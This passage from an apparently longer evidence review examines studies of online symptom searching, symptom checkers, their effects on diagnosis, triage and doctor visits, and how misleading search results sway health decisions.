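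Many participants judged a page by how well it fitted their own experience or what they already believed. One searched for flu symptoms because of a missed flu shot. Another found a page that mentioned a cold, bronchitis or a virus and said, "this is pretty much where I would probably stop". Stopping there could be fatal for someone with the illness in the meningitis vignette.

### A trial in the waiting room

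Levine and Mehrotra had no control group, so we don't know how many people would have changed their answers without searching. Some people do better by thinking about a problem twice. But people who have just written down an answer may be reluctant to abandon it, which would make searching look less useful than it is.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. In *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019) recruited 300 patients at two emergency departments in Baltimore who had new symptoms and whom staff had judged to be less urgent cases. They randomly assigned the patients to three groups. One group used Google with its health features, which led to common diagnoses and information checked by doctors. Another used Google with those features switched off, and the third did not search. Each patient then listed up to three possible diagnoses,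 as did the clinician after taking a history and examining the patient.

At least two diagnoses matched for 27.0% of patients who had the health features, 28.3% of those who had plain Google, and 23.8% of those who did not search. Martin and colleagues conclude that a brief search did not improve accuracy. But they designed the trial to detect a difference of 20 points, and it had little chance of detecting one of four. The two search groups combined did 3.9 points better than the no-search group, with a margin of error from roughly 6 points worse to 14 points better. That is very close to the 4.2 points in the larger study, although the two studies measured accuracy differently and reached different conclusions.

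The trial also compared more searching with less, rather than with none, because nearly half of the patients, including half of the no-search group, had already looked up their symptoms before they arrived. Those who searched in the waiting room typically did so for less than four minutes. The outcome measure was also odd, since a patient who named only the right condition would have failed. On the looser test of at least one match, the group with the health features scored 80.0% and the other two groups about 71%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

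Some patients may have missed the health features because of how they worded their search. Typing "chest pain" brought the features up, but "my chest has been hurting for 2 weeks" did not. Google later fixed this, and a chatbot should handle either wording easily.

Median anxiety fell from 25 to 15 on a 30-point scale both in patients who had the health features and in those who did not search. It stayed at 20 in the group with plain Google. The researchers took the second measurement after the patient had seen the clinician, so the effect of the search can't be separated from that of the visit. Some of the researchers worked at Google, which had an interest in the outcome, though the main result did not favour its product.

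### Ailments that are easy to look up

Searching helped far more in a Dutch experiment. Kwakernaak, Eekhof and colleagues (2019), in *Patients' Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information*, asked 155 adults to identify one of four harmless ailments, such as carpal tunnel syndrome (a trapped nerve at the wrist) or xanthelasma (yellowish fatty patches near the eyes). The share who named the right condition rose from 11% before searching to 44% afterwards.

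The choice of ailments probably explains much of this. The ailments have distinctive signs but names that few laypeople know, and a search engine is good at supplying a missing name. Most of the participants were also highly educated. Another 34 people skipped the search because they said they recognised the condition, but only nine were right. Neither a search engine nor a chatbot can influence people who feel sure enough not to use one.

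The exception was seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that people can mistake for skin cancer. Most participants who saw a picture of it thought it was serious, and most searched for a disease they already suspected instead of describing what they saw. Only 20% reached the right diagnosis, compared with about two thirds for carpal tunnel syndrome and xanthelasma. A person who searches for "melanoma" will find pages about melanoma, and some of the pictures will look similar enough to seem to confirm the suspicion.

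Across all four ailments, people who searched for symptoms were right 50% of the time, compared with 31% for people who searched for a suspected disease. This doesn't prove that searching for symptoms works better, because how people searched depended heavily on which ailment they had been given. When Kwakernaak and colleagues allowed for several factors at once, the predictors of a right answer were the ailment, younger age and the use of high-quality websites.

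### Symptom checkers, the nearest relative of the chatbot

A symptom checker is a website or app that takes a person's symptoms and returns a list of possible diagnoses, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both. Like a chatbot, it responds to the user's own case, but most of the checkers in these studies used fixed rules or tables of probabilities rather than a language model.

Luger, Houston and Suls (2014), in *Older Adult Experience of Online Diagnosis*, asked 79 older adults to diagnose a vignette using either Google or the symptom checker on WebMD, a popular health site. Among those using Google, 39% diagnosed it correctly, compared with 42% of those using the symptom checker. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance in a group this size.

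In the best-known audit, *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (2015), Semigran, Linder and colleagues ran 45 vignettes through 23 symptom checkers. The checkers put the correct diagnosis first in 34% of cases and in their top 20 in 58%. Their triage advice was right in 57% of cases overall, ranging from 80% for emergencies to 33% for cases where self-care was enough. Most later studies have used the same procedure, according to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026).

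Five years later the checkers were no better on average. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, tested 22 checkers on the same 45 vignettes in 2020 and found a median triage accuracy of 55.8%, compared with 59.1% in the 2015 data. The type of error had changed. In 2015 the checkers over-triaged almost three times as often as they under-triaged, but by 2020 the two errors were nearly equally common, and the checkers missed more than 40% of emergencies. The two samples only partly overlapped, and five of the eight checkers in both had improved.

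An average is a poor guide to any one symptom checker's accuracy. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies, in which the first diagnosis was right in 19% to 38% of cases and average triage accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. The diagnostic accuracy of WebMD's checker alone ranged from 3% to 53%, depending on the conditions tested. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) reports one of the best triage results, with a Swedish checker right in 91% of real cases that had earlier been triaged wrongly. But the paper's authors had ties to a digital health company, and if most of those cases were urgent ones that somebody had missed, any cautious tool would have done well on them.

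Doctors are much better at diagnosis than online symptom checkers. *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues, 2023) covers two studies in which general practitioners gave the right diagnosis first in 72% and 71% of vignettes, compared with 34% and 26% for the checkers.

Laypeople are a closer comparison for symptom checkers. Kopka and colleagues found that laypeople without help had average triage accuracies of 47% to 62%, while individual checkers ranged from 11.5% to 90%. For diagnosis, the review by Wallace and colleagues found that checkers included the right answer in their top three in 33% to 58% of cases. Levine and Mehrotra found 54% accuracy among people who had searched, which is near the top of that range. The cases differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that a typical checker diagnoses better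 than a layperson with a search engine.

Overall accuracy figures also don't show how many people a cautious symptom checker sends to a doctor unnecessarily. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, consider a checker that recommends professional care in 85% of episodes, as some do. Suppose that 20 of every 100 users need a doctor and the checker catches 18 of them. Then 67 of the 85 people it sends to a doctor did not need to go. Of the 80 people who could have stayed at home, it correctly tells only 13, or 16%, to do so.

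A symptom checker's good advice helps only if people follow it. In a German trial, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*) asked 301 people for a triage decision on a vignette based on a real patient's own description, then showed them the advice of Ada, one of the better symptom checkers. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%, mostly because more people recognised cases that needed only self-care.

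That is a much bigger improvement in triage than searching produced, but 73% of participants still kept their first decision. Of the 170 who were wrong at first and received correct advice, only 63 changed to the right answer. Keeping the first decision also helped some people, since 21 of the 29 who were right at first and received wrong advice ignored it. The researchers entered the symptoms themselves, so the trial leaves out any mistakes people would have made in describing them.

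### How far vignettes can be trusted

Most of these results come from people imagining an illness, and the cases were very clear-cut. Doctors could diagnose 96% of Levine and Mehrotra's vignettes without asking a question or examining anyone. Real searchers are probably right less than 54% of the time, though it is hard to say whether searching would improve their accuracy by more or less than four points.

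Studies of real patients in emergency departments, like the Canadian clinic survey of anxiety, miss anyone whom a search persuaded to stay home. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues argue that a sound test would recruit people before they fall ill, record each episode of symptoms, and have a panel of doctors judge afterwards what the problem was and what care it needed.

They calculate that such a study would need 310 life-threatening episodes to measure accuracy to within about five percentage points. If these make up 0.5% of the problems that people look up, the study would need 62,000 episodes in total. The two broadest studies of the general population so far each checked the answers for fewer than 200 people.

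Levine and Mehrotra also did not follow anyone up, so a correct diagnosis in their study does not show that anyone's health improved. Kopka and colleagues leave diagnosis out of their review because they think a specific diagnosis is of little use to a layperson, who needs to know where to go for care and how soon. That seems too strong, since it is useful to learn that the patches near your eyes are xanthelasma and not cancer. The argument is more convincing for emergencies.

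### What a chatbot has to beat

For a broad mix of conditions, the best estimate is that searching helps about four more people in every hundred reach the right diagnosis and does not change how accurately they triage themselves. The gain can be many times larger for a distinctive but unfamiliar minor ailment. The four-point figure is uncertain because it comes from a study without a control group, and the randomised trial is too small to confirm it. Neither study provides evidence that searching makes people's judgments worse on average.

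The fair comparison is between people using a chatbot and people using a search engine. A chatbot's own score on a neatly typed vignette doesn't measure how well people do with its help, because they can leave much of its good advice unused, as the German trial showed. The British trial by Bean and colleagues comes closer to the fair comparison. The search figures date from 2016 to 2019, before AI summaries appeared above the links, so searching may work better or worse today.

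A chatbot could improve diagnosis most for the two in five people who were wrong both before and after they searched, if its follow-up questions can lead them to drop a mistaken guess.

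## Does searching delay care, and what do patients gain from it?

Doctors have reason to worry both that searching will delay care patients need and that it will prompt visits they don't need. A man with chest pain might read that indigestion is a common cause and stay at home with a heart attack, while a woman with a tension headache might read about brain tumours and take an appointment that somebody else needed. These effects would cancel out in a count of total visits. In Levine and Mehrotra's vignette study, searching moved people towards the right level of urgency about as often as towards the wrong one, but the cases were hypothetical, so the study can't show what people do about their own symptoms.

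### What people say they did

Van Riel, Auwerx and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of Dr Google on doctor–patient encounters in primary care*, surveyed 718 adults in Belgium who looked up health information online. About 26% said that searching usually or always made them more likely to visit their GP (family doctor) than they had intended. About 14% said they usually or always dropped a planned visit after searching. Frequent searchers were more likely to drop planned visits. The questions were about habits rather than particular illnesses, so we can't tell whether the dropped visits mattered.

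American surveys also suggest that searching often prompts people to seek care. In one survey of 3,014 adults, which Mueller and colleagues include in their review, 46% of those who had tried to diagnose themselves online said what they read made them think they needed a professional, and about 35% never saw one about the problem, though many of their problems may have been trivial. In another survey, people who looked up symptoms were 2.5 times as likely to contact a health professional as people who searched for other health information, which is unsurprising because people who look up symptoms are more likely to have them.

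The review also reports that most users of NHS Direct, then the official website of Britain's health service, still sought help after searching, though sometimes with less urgency and anxiety. This finding comes from interviews with 26 people. It shows that searching can make people feel less urgency about seeking care, but not how often this happens. Nobody checked whether the people who delayed were right to, as someone with a cold would be.

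### Following searchers to the hospital

People forget what they searched for and why they went to the doctor. White and Horvitz (2013), in *From Web Search to Healthcare Utilization*, used phone records instead of people's recollections. They took a year of data from 34,540 people who used Microsoft's Bing app and had agreed to share their location, which the app recorded only when they searched. The researchers counted a likely visit when someone looked up a symptom and, within 90 days, searched again less than 200 metres from a hospital or other medical site. They left out people who had searched near a site before looking up any symptom, since those people might live or work there. This left 3,121 people and 5,642 likely visits.

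People who visited a medical facility within 36 hours of a symptom search arrived sooner after looking up chest pain or headache than after looking up joint pain or nausea. So searching did not stop these people from treating the more worrying symptoms as more urgent. But people with chest pain go to hospital quickly anyway, and the study did not compare them with people who had the same pain and didn't search. The timing analysis also left out people who never went to a medical facility.

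The researchers looked separately at searches for care itself, such as "dermatologist" with a postcode. A likely visit followed within 30 days of 12.8% of these searches, compared with 2.3% of searches in general. People who made the other 87% of searches for care may still have seen a doctor. Nearly nine in ten of the medical sites on the researchers' list were hospitals or emergency and surgical services, so the study would have missed many trips to a family doctor. It would also have missed visits by people who didn't use their phones while there. Some of the visits it did count may have been to see a sick relative.

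### Delay when the illness is serious

Delay matters most for illnesses that are dangerous and easier to treat early. Mueller and colleagues found one relevant study of cancer, a survey of 242 Americans diagnosed with colorectal cancer in the previous six months. A quarter had looked up their symptoms before the diagnosis. A quarter of those, or about 15 people, said what they found had persuaded them to see a professional.

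The searchers' cancers were not at a later stage than the other patients'. This is mildly reassuring, because the searchers would probably have had more advanced disease if searching often delayed care by months. But with only about 60 searchers, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The searchers were also more hesitant to discuss their symptoms with a professional. This hesitancy may have led them to search, since they were more likely to have symptoms that people find embarrassing, such as a change in bowel habits.

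The evidence on heart attacks and strokes is even thinner. None of the 32 studies in the review recruited people who had had either. The closest evidence is *Navigating chest pain online* (van Dijkman, de Boer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people reading about chest pain on Thuisarts, a public website run by the Dutch College of General Practitioners. Among those who found the page helpful, 14% said they contacted a health professional immediately, 26% within the following days, and 60% not at all.

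Most of those who waited were probably right to do so. Only 5% of respondents had all three features of typical angina, the pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. These features are a tight feeling, onset with exertion, and relief with rest. People whose pain resembled heart pain had nearly five times the odds of seeking help immediately, though the margin of error runs from 1.3 to 16. More worryingly, 27% of respondents said their pain was continuous or so bad that they could do nothing.

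The survey can't show whether anyone waited too long. Only about one in ten people who opened it began answering, and people having a heart attack are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire. Because the invitation appeared on the web page, some answers may describe plans rather than actions. Van Dijkman and colleagues did not check what people did or what caused their pain.

### The people who never reach the waiting room

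Much of the research recruits patients in clinics and hospitals, so it misses people who searched and then stayed at home. Suppose 1,000 people look up a symptom. Because of what they read, 100 of them see a doctor when they otherwise wouldn't have, and another 100 stay at home when they otherwise would have gone. The number of visits hasn't changed, but a researcher in the waiting room will meet the first 100 and none of the second, and may conclude that searching increases visits.

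Samples like this therefore exaggerate how much searching leads people to seek care. They leave out both a possible harm of searching, dangerous delay, and a possible benefit, sensible self-care. Like the Canadian clinic survey of anxiety, they also make searching look more frightening than it is.

Another survey of Microsoft employees, reported in *From Health Search to Health Care* (White and Horvitz, 2014), asked 489 people who could remember their last visit to a medical facility what had put them "over the threshold" for going. Information found online played a part for 22% of them, and for 31% of those who rated their medical knowledge as low. Because everyone in the survey had gone, it also could not show whether searching leads people to skip a visit.

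Samples of people with a serious diagnosis leave out a different group, the many people who read that their symptoms were probably harmless, stayed at home and got better. A survey at a cancer clinic can detect delays among patients whom searching falsely reassured, because they usually reach a clinic eventually. But since it misses people with the same symptoms who were correctly reassured, it can make reassurance look more dangerous than it is. Surveys of chatbot users in either setting will have the same gaps.

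The Belgian survey partly avoids the problem because it also recruited people online and in the street. A more thorough solution is to count visits across a whole population, including people who made none.

### An estimate from cable laws

Comparing how often searchers and non-searchers see doctors is misleading even in a whole population, because illness makes people do both. Suziedelyte (2012), in *How does searching for health information on the Internet affect individuals' demand*, tried to get around this with an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how likely people are to search but affects their doctor visits in no other way. If doctor visits differ with that variable, searching must be the cause.

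Suziedelyte used surveys of 16,677 American adults from 2003 to 2008. The instrument was state law on whether telecommunications companies could run their networks across public land. Laws that made this easier should increase internet service, and so searching, without directly affecting people's health. Other things being equal, people in places with such laws were 4 percentage points more likely to have looked up health information for themselves.

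In an ordinary comparison that adjusted for age, sex, race, education and marital status, searchers made 1.17 more visits a year than non-searchers, against an average of 4.2. The instrumental-variable estimate was 4.08 more visits, but its standard error was 1.93, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 7.9. The study gives some reason to think that searching increased visits, but its estimate is too imprecise to show by how much.

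Even the direction of the estimated effect depends on the cable laws having no other link to doctor visits. The estimate is a small difference in visits divided by a small difference in searching. It implies that people in the states with favourable laws each made about 0.16 more visits a year (4.08 × 0.04), and the method attributes all of that difference to the extra searching. But the states with less favourable laws include Alaska, Wyoming and North Dakota, where many people live far from a doctor. If distance alone reduced visits in the less favourable group by an average of 0.1 per person a year, it would account for more than half of the result.

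The estimate is also surprisingly large. If illness drives both searching and visits, removing its influence should shrink the estimate, but the estimate more than tripled. Suziedelyte infers that people who search would otherwise see doctors less often than average. Given the margin of error, chance could also explain the difference. Wagner and Jimison's earlier *Computerized Health Information and the Demand for Medical Care* (2003), which also used instrumental variables, found a small fall in visits that was indistinguishable from zero.

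### What happened after the Dutch launched a website

Evidence from the Netherlands points the other way. The website Thuisarts went online in March 2012, with plain advice on hundreds of health topics and on when to call a GP. Dutch researchers studied its effect using an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before an event forward and compares the projection with what happened.

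The data covered 18.1 million GP consultations from 2009 to 2014, involving about 912,000 patients. Monthly consultations per 1,000 patients were rising by about 0.8 each month before the launch and fell by about 0.8 each month afterwards. Two years after the launch, consultations were 12% below the projection. Most of the change was in telephone consultations, which tend to be for less urgent problems, and there was no clear fall among children aged 16 and under.

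In a time series, anything else that happened around the same time can look like an effect of the website. To check for this, the researchers looked at consultations for head injuries, premenstrual syndrome and contact eczema, which the site did not cover or which few people read about there. These consultations did not change, which makes a general shift in Dutch health care a less likely explanation. But the check included only three fairly uncommon problems, and the researchers chose two of them after planning the rest of the analysis.

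The fall looks too big for the website alone to explain. Nationwide, it would mean 675,000 fewer consultations in March 2014. The site had 2.9 million page views a month at the end of that year, after its readership had grown further. Even with that many views, the site would have had to prevent about one consultation for every four page views, and many readers view more than one page. The site probably reduced consultations, but by less than 12%.

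The researchers did not measure whether anyone's health suffered. Fewer visits could mean that people sensibly treated minor problems at home, or that some missed care they needed.

### Can a website reduce visits safely?

Little, Stuart and colleagues (2016), in *Primary care randomised controlled trial of a tailored interactive website*, tested a site called Internet Doctor in Britain and looked at both visits and possible harm. The site gave people tailored advice on managing coughs, colds and similar infections, and told those with severe symptoms to seek help promptly. Little and colleagues estimated that access to the site cut GP consultations by about 25%.

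Hospital admissions were only a quarter as common in the website group. They might have been more common if the site had kept seriously ill people at home. But admissions were rare, so the margin of error is wide, from a 95% reduction to a 12% increase. The trial therefore gives no sign of harmful delay and makes a large rise in admissions unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

An earlier trial of the same site, *Evaluation of a Web-based Intervention Providing Tailored Advice for Self-management* (2010), suggests that advising people to seek care may not make them more inclined to do so. The site recommended contacting health services for 45 of the 146 symptoms on which it gave advice. Among the 21 people who received this recommendation and completed the follow-up, the intention to see a doctor fell by more than it did among people told they could manage at home. However, the group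 was very small, and its members had started with a stronger intention, which left more room for a fall.

These results are easier to reconcile with Suziedelyte's if the effect of searching depends on what people read. Van Dijkman and colleagues argue that symptom checkers tend to increase consultations because their advice is cautious, while evidence-based information sites reduce them by helping people manage on their own. Suziedelyte's survey covered whatever Americans found online between 2003 and 2008, while Thuisarts and Internet Doctor gave people consistent advice from doctors on when they needed care. On this view, a chatbot could increase or reduce visits, depending on its advice.

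### What patients gain at the appointment

Many searchers see a doctor, and some say the search made the visit more useful. Cocco, Zordan and colleagues (2018), in *Dr Google in the ED*, surveyed patients at emergency departments in Melbourne. According to InSight+'s *Dr Google not such a dodgy doctor after all*, 34.8% of the 400 patients had looked up the problem that brought them in. Nearly half regularly looked up health information, and of these, 77.3% reported a net positive effect from searching and 16% a net negative one.

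HealthExec's *Patients may be more informed, engaged when Googling symptoms before ED visits* reports that about 80% of patients said searching had helped them understand the doctor, while 40% said it had made them more worried. Only about 9% said they more than rarely changed a doctor's treatment plan because of something they had read. So searching can worry people and still help them, and few of these patients saw it as a substitute for the doctor's advice.

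These are patients' own judgments, and nobody tested how well they understood what the doctor said. People who had read that their symptoms could wait were also less likely to be in the waiting room, so the survey underrepresents them. *eHealth literacy in emergency care* (2026), a review, reports that the share of emergency patients who search beforehand ranges from 15% to 63.3% across studies.

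Other studies describe how searching helps patients. In two small studies covered by Mueller and colleagues, patients searched before an appointment to prepare questions and to learn enough to follow the answers. In an earlier Microsoft survey described by White and Horvitz, 65% of those who brought web content to a consultation said it helped them take an active part. Patients also search after the visit. One person in White and Horvitz's later survey read about a drug's side effects before deciding whether to fill the prescription.

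*Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2017), a systematic review, found 15 articles on how searching affects that relationship. Patients said they felt more confident and more in control during the consultation and understood their condition better. The doctor's receptiveness and communication skills also influenced how patients thought searching affected the relationship.

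A doctor can correct a mistake or follow up a good idea from a patient's search only if the patient mentions it. *A mixed methods systematic review of the effects of patient online self-diagnosing* (2020) identifies the decision to disclose a search as a separate theme. In one American study described by Mueller and colleagues, new rheumatology patients who had searched were less likely than others to want to challenge their doctor's advice, and they worried about seeming to question it.

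### What doctors think

Doctors are less positive than patients about online health searches. *Online enquiries and health concerns* (2023) reports a survey of 2,532 German GPs, of whom 53% thought regular online research tended to harm the doctor–patient relationship and 19% thought it tended to help. They were more evenly divided about its effect on patients' understanding and health behaviour, with 41% expecting negative consequences and 31% positive ones. Many said it confused patients or gave them wrong expectations.

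Only a quarter of the GPs approached completed the survey, and those with strong complaints may have been more likely to reply. GPs also don't see patients who solve minor problems at home, but they easily remember anxious patients who bring in stacks of printouts. However, GPs can spot errors that patients would not notice, and they know how much of a short appointment they spend correcting them.

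Searching may also lead to unnecessary tests. *Consulting "Dr. Google"* (2025) surveyed patients and doctors. Most patients described a good relationship with their doctor, but 65.2% of the doctors said they practised defensive medicine, which the study defined as including needless tests ordered to satisfy patients and avoid conflict. The figure doesn't show how many of those tests resulted from patients' searches.

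Van Riel and colleagues interviewed nine Belgian GPs, who were much more favourable. Eight described positive effects on the consultation, because searches revealed what patients feared and expected. The group was small and came from a single professional network, so the German survey is better evidence of what GPs think.

### Missed diagnoses and poor access to care

Some of the Belgian GPs said a patient's own research had contributed to a diagnosis or taught the GP something new. This is the strongest argument for searching, since a patient with a rare disease has far more time to read about it than a busy doctor. Mueller and colleagues also found that some rheumatology patients had searched because doctors had not explained their symptoms. But we can't tell from these findings how often searching uncovers a condition that doctors have missed. To judge the benefit, researchers would also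 need to count the wrong suggestions that took doctors time and tests to rule out.

Searching may also help people who find it hard to see a doctor or talk to one. *Consumer Demand for Health Information on the Internet* (2004) found that people who faced higher costs for information from professionals were more likely to look online. Mueller and colleagues studied visitors to a British menopause website who watched a video of people describing how they had sought help for vaginal and urinary symptoms. Of those who had been too embarrassed to see a professional, 73% said they would now do so, though the study did not record whether they did.

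In Suziedelyte's data, uninsured people who searched had not, on the whole, stopped seeing doctors, though the cost of a visit could have led them to search instead. They made 0.8 more visits a year than uninsured people who did not search. Among the insured, the difference was 1.1 visits. These figures come from the ordinary comparison, so illness could explain much of both differences.

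## How does false information in search results change health decisions?

Patients who have run out of treatments or cannot get to a doctor depend heavily on the accuracy of what they find online. Wei Zexi, a Chinese student with a rare cancer called synovial sarcoma, died in April 2016 at 21. Conventional treatment had failed, and his family had reportedly spent 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) on an experimental therapy that Wei found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. A friend using Google outside China later told him that no scientific evidence supported it. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) begin *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* with this case, then test how far search results can mislead people about treatments.

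A false claim can harm a searcher only if someone publishes it, a search engine ranks it where people look, and the searcher sees it, believes it and acts on it. The evidence on belief is good because researchers can control what people see in experiments. Audits and click records show fairly well what search engines rank highly and what people open. There is much less evidence on what people do next, and almost none on who falls ill as a result.

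### False claims on the results page

White and Hassan, whose research Pogacar and colleagues build on, compared a major search engine's results with Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence on a treatment. On average, 81% of the top ten results for a treatment described it as helpful, 12% as inconclusive and 7% as unhelpful. The 81% is not an error rate, since many treatments do help, but the same line of research found that results favoured "helpful" even for treatments with inconclusive or negative evidence.

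Part of the cause may be that people publish few pages saying that a treatment does not help. For some of the treatments in their experiment, Pogacar's team struggled to find eight such pages, so they made up the number with pages about side effects or possible harm. This is only weak evidence of a bias in what people publish, because some of those treatments may work, in which case few pages would say otherwise.

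Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, found a similar bias toward "yes" in Baidu, Sogou and the Chinese version of Bing. They used 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real search records, with health as the largest topic. A user who believed the first result with a definite answer would have been right more than 88% of the time when the true answer was yes, but only 32% to 45% of the time when it was no. Answering "yes" every time would have been right for 69% of the questions, and no system in the test, including the AI ones, scored above 79% on the questions it answered definitely. These figures are approximate because language models produced the answer key and labelled the search results, and their labels for the results matched human judgments only 80% of the time in a sample.

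### Tilting the results

Pogacar and colleagues asked 60 university students whether each of ten treatments worked. According to the Cochrane reviews, five did, such as melatonin for jet lag, and five did not, such as cinnamon for diabetes. Students could answer "helps", "does not help" or "inconclusive", and the last was always wrong. They judged two treatments without search results. For each of the others, they saw a mock results page with ten links, either eight or two of them accurate. The first accurate link was ranked either first or third.

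| Results shown | Place of first accurate link | Right answer | Opposite of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 43% | 20% |
| Eight accurate, two false | First | 70% | 6% |
| Eight accurate, two false | Third | 59% | 13% |
| Two accurate, eight false | First | 23% | 35% |
| Two accurate, eight false | Third | 23% | 41% |

Overall, students were right 65% of the time with mostly accurate search results and 23% of the time with mostly false ones. Random guessing among the three answers would have been right 33% of the time. Students gave fewer right answers with mostly false results than with no results, and nearly all of that drop was matched by a rise in answers that were the opposite of the truth. The share answering "inconclusive" was almost the same, at 39% with mostly false results and 37% with none.

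The experiment used a small group of students who had nothing at stake and could not type a new query. A page of mostly false results is also realistic only for some treatments. If about 80% of results favour whatever treatment a person looks up, someone searching for a treatment that works will see mostly accurate results.

Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto (2014), in *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs*, let people choose their own search terms but controlled which sites could appear. In the larger of their two experiments, 197 online workers spent ten minutes looking up vaccination in late 2012. For five groups, none, four, six, eight or all of every ten results came from anti-vaccine sites, with those results listed first. A sixth group used ordinary Google.

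People who saw a larger share of anti-vaccine results knew less about vaccines afterwards and were more afraid of side effects. But people who saw four anti-vaccine sites among ten results were about as afraid as people who saw only anti-vaccine sites, and both groups were more afraid than people who saw none. Since those four sites were at the top, the experiment can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of their rank.

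The ordinary Google group was also more fearful than the group with no anti-vaccine sites, and it did not clearly differ from any of the other groups. This suggests that Google offered little protection in 2012, but most groups had only about 30 people, so it doesn't prove that Google was as misleading as a page full of anti-vaccine sites. Allam and colleagues questioned people straight after their searches, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effects lasted.

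### One extract at the top

Search engines often copy a passage from one web page into a box above the links to try to answer the question directly. Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, cite estimates that these boxes appear in 13% to 27% of searches. They asked 96 British adults about four of the treatments from Pogacar's experiment, before and after showing them a results page.

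The share of correct answers fell from 62.5% to 32.3% when the extract was wrong and rose from 60.4% to 75.0% when it was right. People's confidence in their answers rose to 4.89 on a seven-point scale in both cases.

The paper's significance tests overstate the evidence. The test statistic for the wrong extract is 226, more than twice the largest value that 96 people could produce. The published figures are consistent with counting each person ten times, once per result on the page. When each person is counted once, 33 people went from right to wrong after seeing the wrong extract and 4 went from wrong to right, a difference still far larger than chance would be likely to produce. After the right extract, 24 people improved and 10 got worse, which is weaker evidence of a benefit.

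Participants could read only the extracts because they could not open the pages. But *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), in which participants visited few pages, found that wrong AI summaries also made people's answers less accurate.

### Rank and the last page read

Wang, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) suggest that people trust Google to put the best results at the top and may not think critically about them. Most people seem unaware of how search engines choose and order results, according to *Manipulating Google's Knowledge Graph Box to Counter Biased Information Processing* (2016).

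In Pogacar's experiment, the proportion of accurate links on the results page mattered more than the position of the first accurate one. On pages with mostly accurate links, moving the first accurate link from third place to first raised the accuracy of people's decisions from 59% to 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. The move had no effect on pages with mostly false links.

Abualsaud and Smucker (2019), in *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions*, reanalyzed the click records from that experiment. When most of the results were false, students whose last click was on an accurate page gave the right answer 41% of the time, compared with 18% for those whose last click was on a false one. For the first page opened, the figures were 29% and 21%. People may give more weight to what they have just read, or they may stop once they find a page that fits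 what they already think. The experiment did not record what students believed beforehand. A 2007 experimental study co-written by Enrico Coiera, described in HospiMedica's *Internet medical search results highlight prior bias*, found that both the first and the last document had extra influence.

### The wording of the query and the pull of "yes"

The searcher's wording also affects which claims rank highest. *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, by White and Horvitz, summarises earlier research which found that query words such as "can" and "help" contribute to the tilt towards positive results.

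Sarah Presch, a director at the search-marketing company Dragon Metrics, found that the wording of a Google search can change which part of an article Google shows, Search Engine Journal reported. Searching for "link between coffee and hypertension" brought up an extract about caffeine causing spikes in blood pressure. Searching for "no link between coffee and hypertension" brought up an extract from the same Mayo Clinic article about caffeine having no long-term effect. Both statements can be true, since a brief spike need not raise blood pressure permanently. But each searcher saw only the statement that matched the query, and favoring reputable sites would not have fixed this because the source was already reputable.

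People also lean towards "yes" when they read search results. *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (White, 2013) combined a survey, human ratings of search results and a large set of search records. It found that searchers favoured positive answers to yes-or-no health questions more than doctors' answers to the same questions would justify, and that the search engine's results were also biased.

Pogacar and colleagues attribute a similar pattern to hope. When shown search results, their students were right about 55% of the time for treatments that work and 33% of the time for those that do not. Hope can't be the whole explanation, since White's later *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* found a drift towards "yes" on questions such as "is congestive heart failure a heart attack?", where "yes" is not good news. Some of the gap in Pogacar's experiment may also come from the pages about side effects,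 which were weaker evidence against a treatment than pages saying it did not help.

The bias towards "yes" makes some false beliefs harder to correct. Pogacar and colleagues report that White could get people to answer correctly 74.9% of the time when the correct answer was "yes". When it was "no", accuracy reached only 63.1%, even with mostly "no" results, all ranked above the "yes" results.

### What people already believe

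*Belief Dynamics in Web Search* also found that searching changed people's existing beliefs only slightly, which seems to conflict with the large shifts in Pogacar's experiment. A difference in method may partly explain this. Pogacar and colleagues did not ask students for their views first, because students who then changed their minds would have had to admit a mistake. But Bink and colleagues did ask first, and still found a large shift after people saw a wrong extract.

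How firmly people hold their beliefs probably matters more. Bink and colleagues chose treatments that most people in an earlier test were unsure about. When they showed participants an extract that contradicted their first answer, 67% of those with low confidence changed their minds, compared with 43% of those with high confidence. Knowing a treatment well also gave Pogacar's students some protection. When most of the search results were false, these students were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, but students who saw no results were right 43% of the time.

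When White and Horvitz balanced the number and order of search results for and against each treatment, people still favoured information that supported what they already believed. A false claim about an unfamiliar treatment is therefore likely to change more minds than one about a subject like vaccination, on which many people already hold a view. Accurate results may also do little to change the minds of people who are already mistaken.

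### Who checks the source?

In a 2002 *BMJ* study, Gunther Eysenbach and Christian Köhler ran focus groups and interviews and watched people look up health questions. Participants explored only the first few links, according to *Health Information Literacy and Competencies of Information Age Students*. Some looked for a credible source or a professional design, but many did not read the "about us" page or find out who owned the site. California Healthline's *Patients Often Use 'Suboptimal' Techniques to Search for Health Information Online* reports that few noticed and remembered which sites their information came from. The researchers cautioned that participants may have felt hurried, and that people might check more carefully when their own health was at stake.

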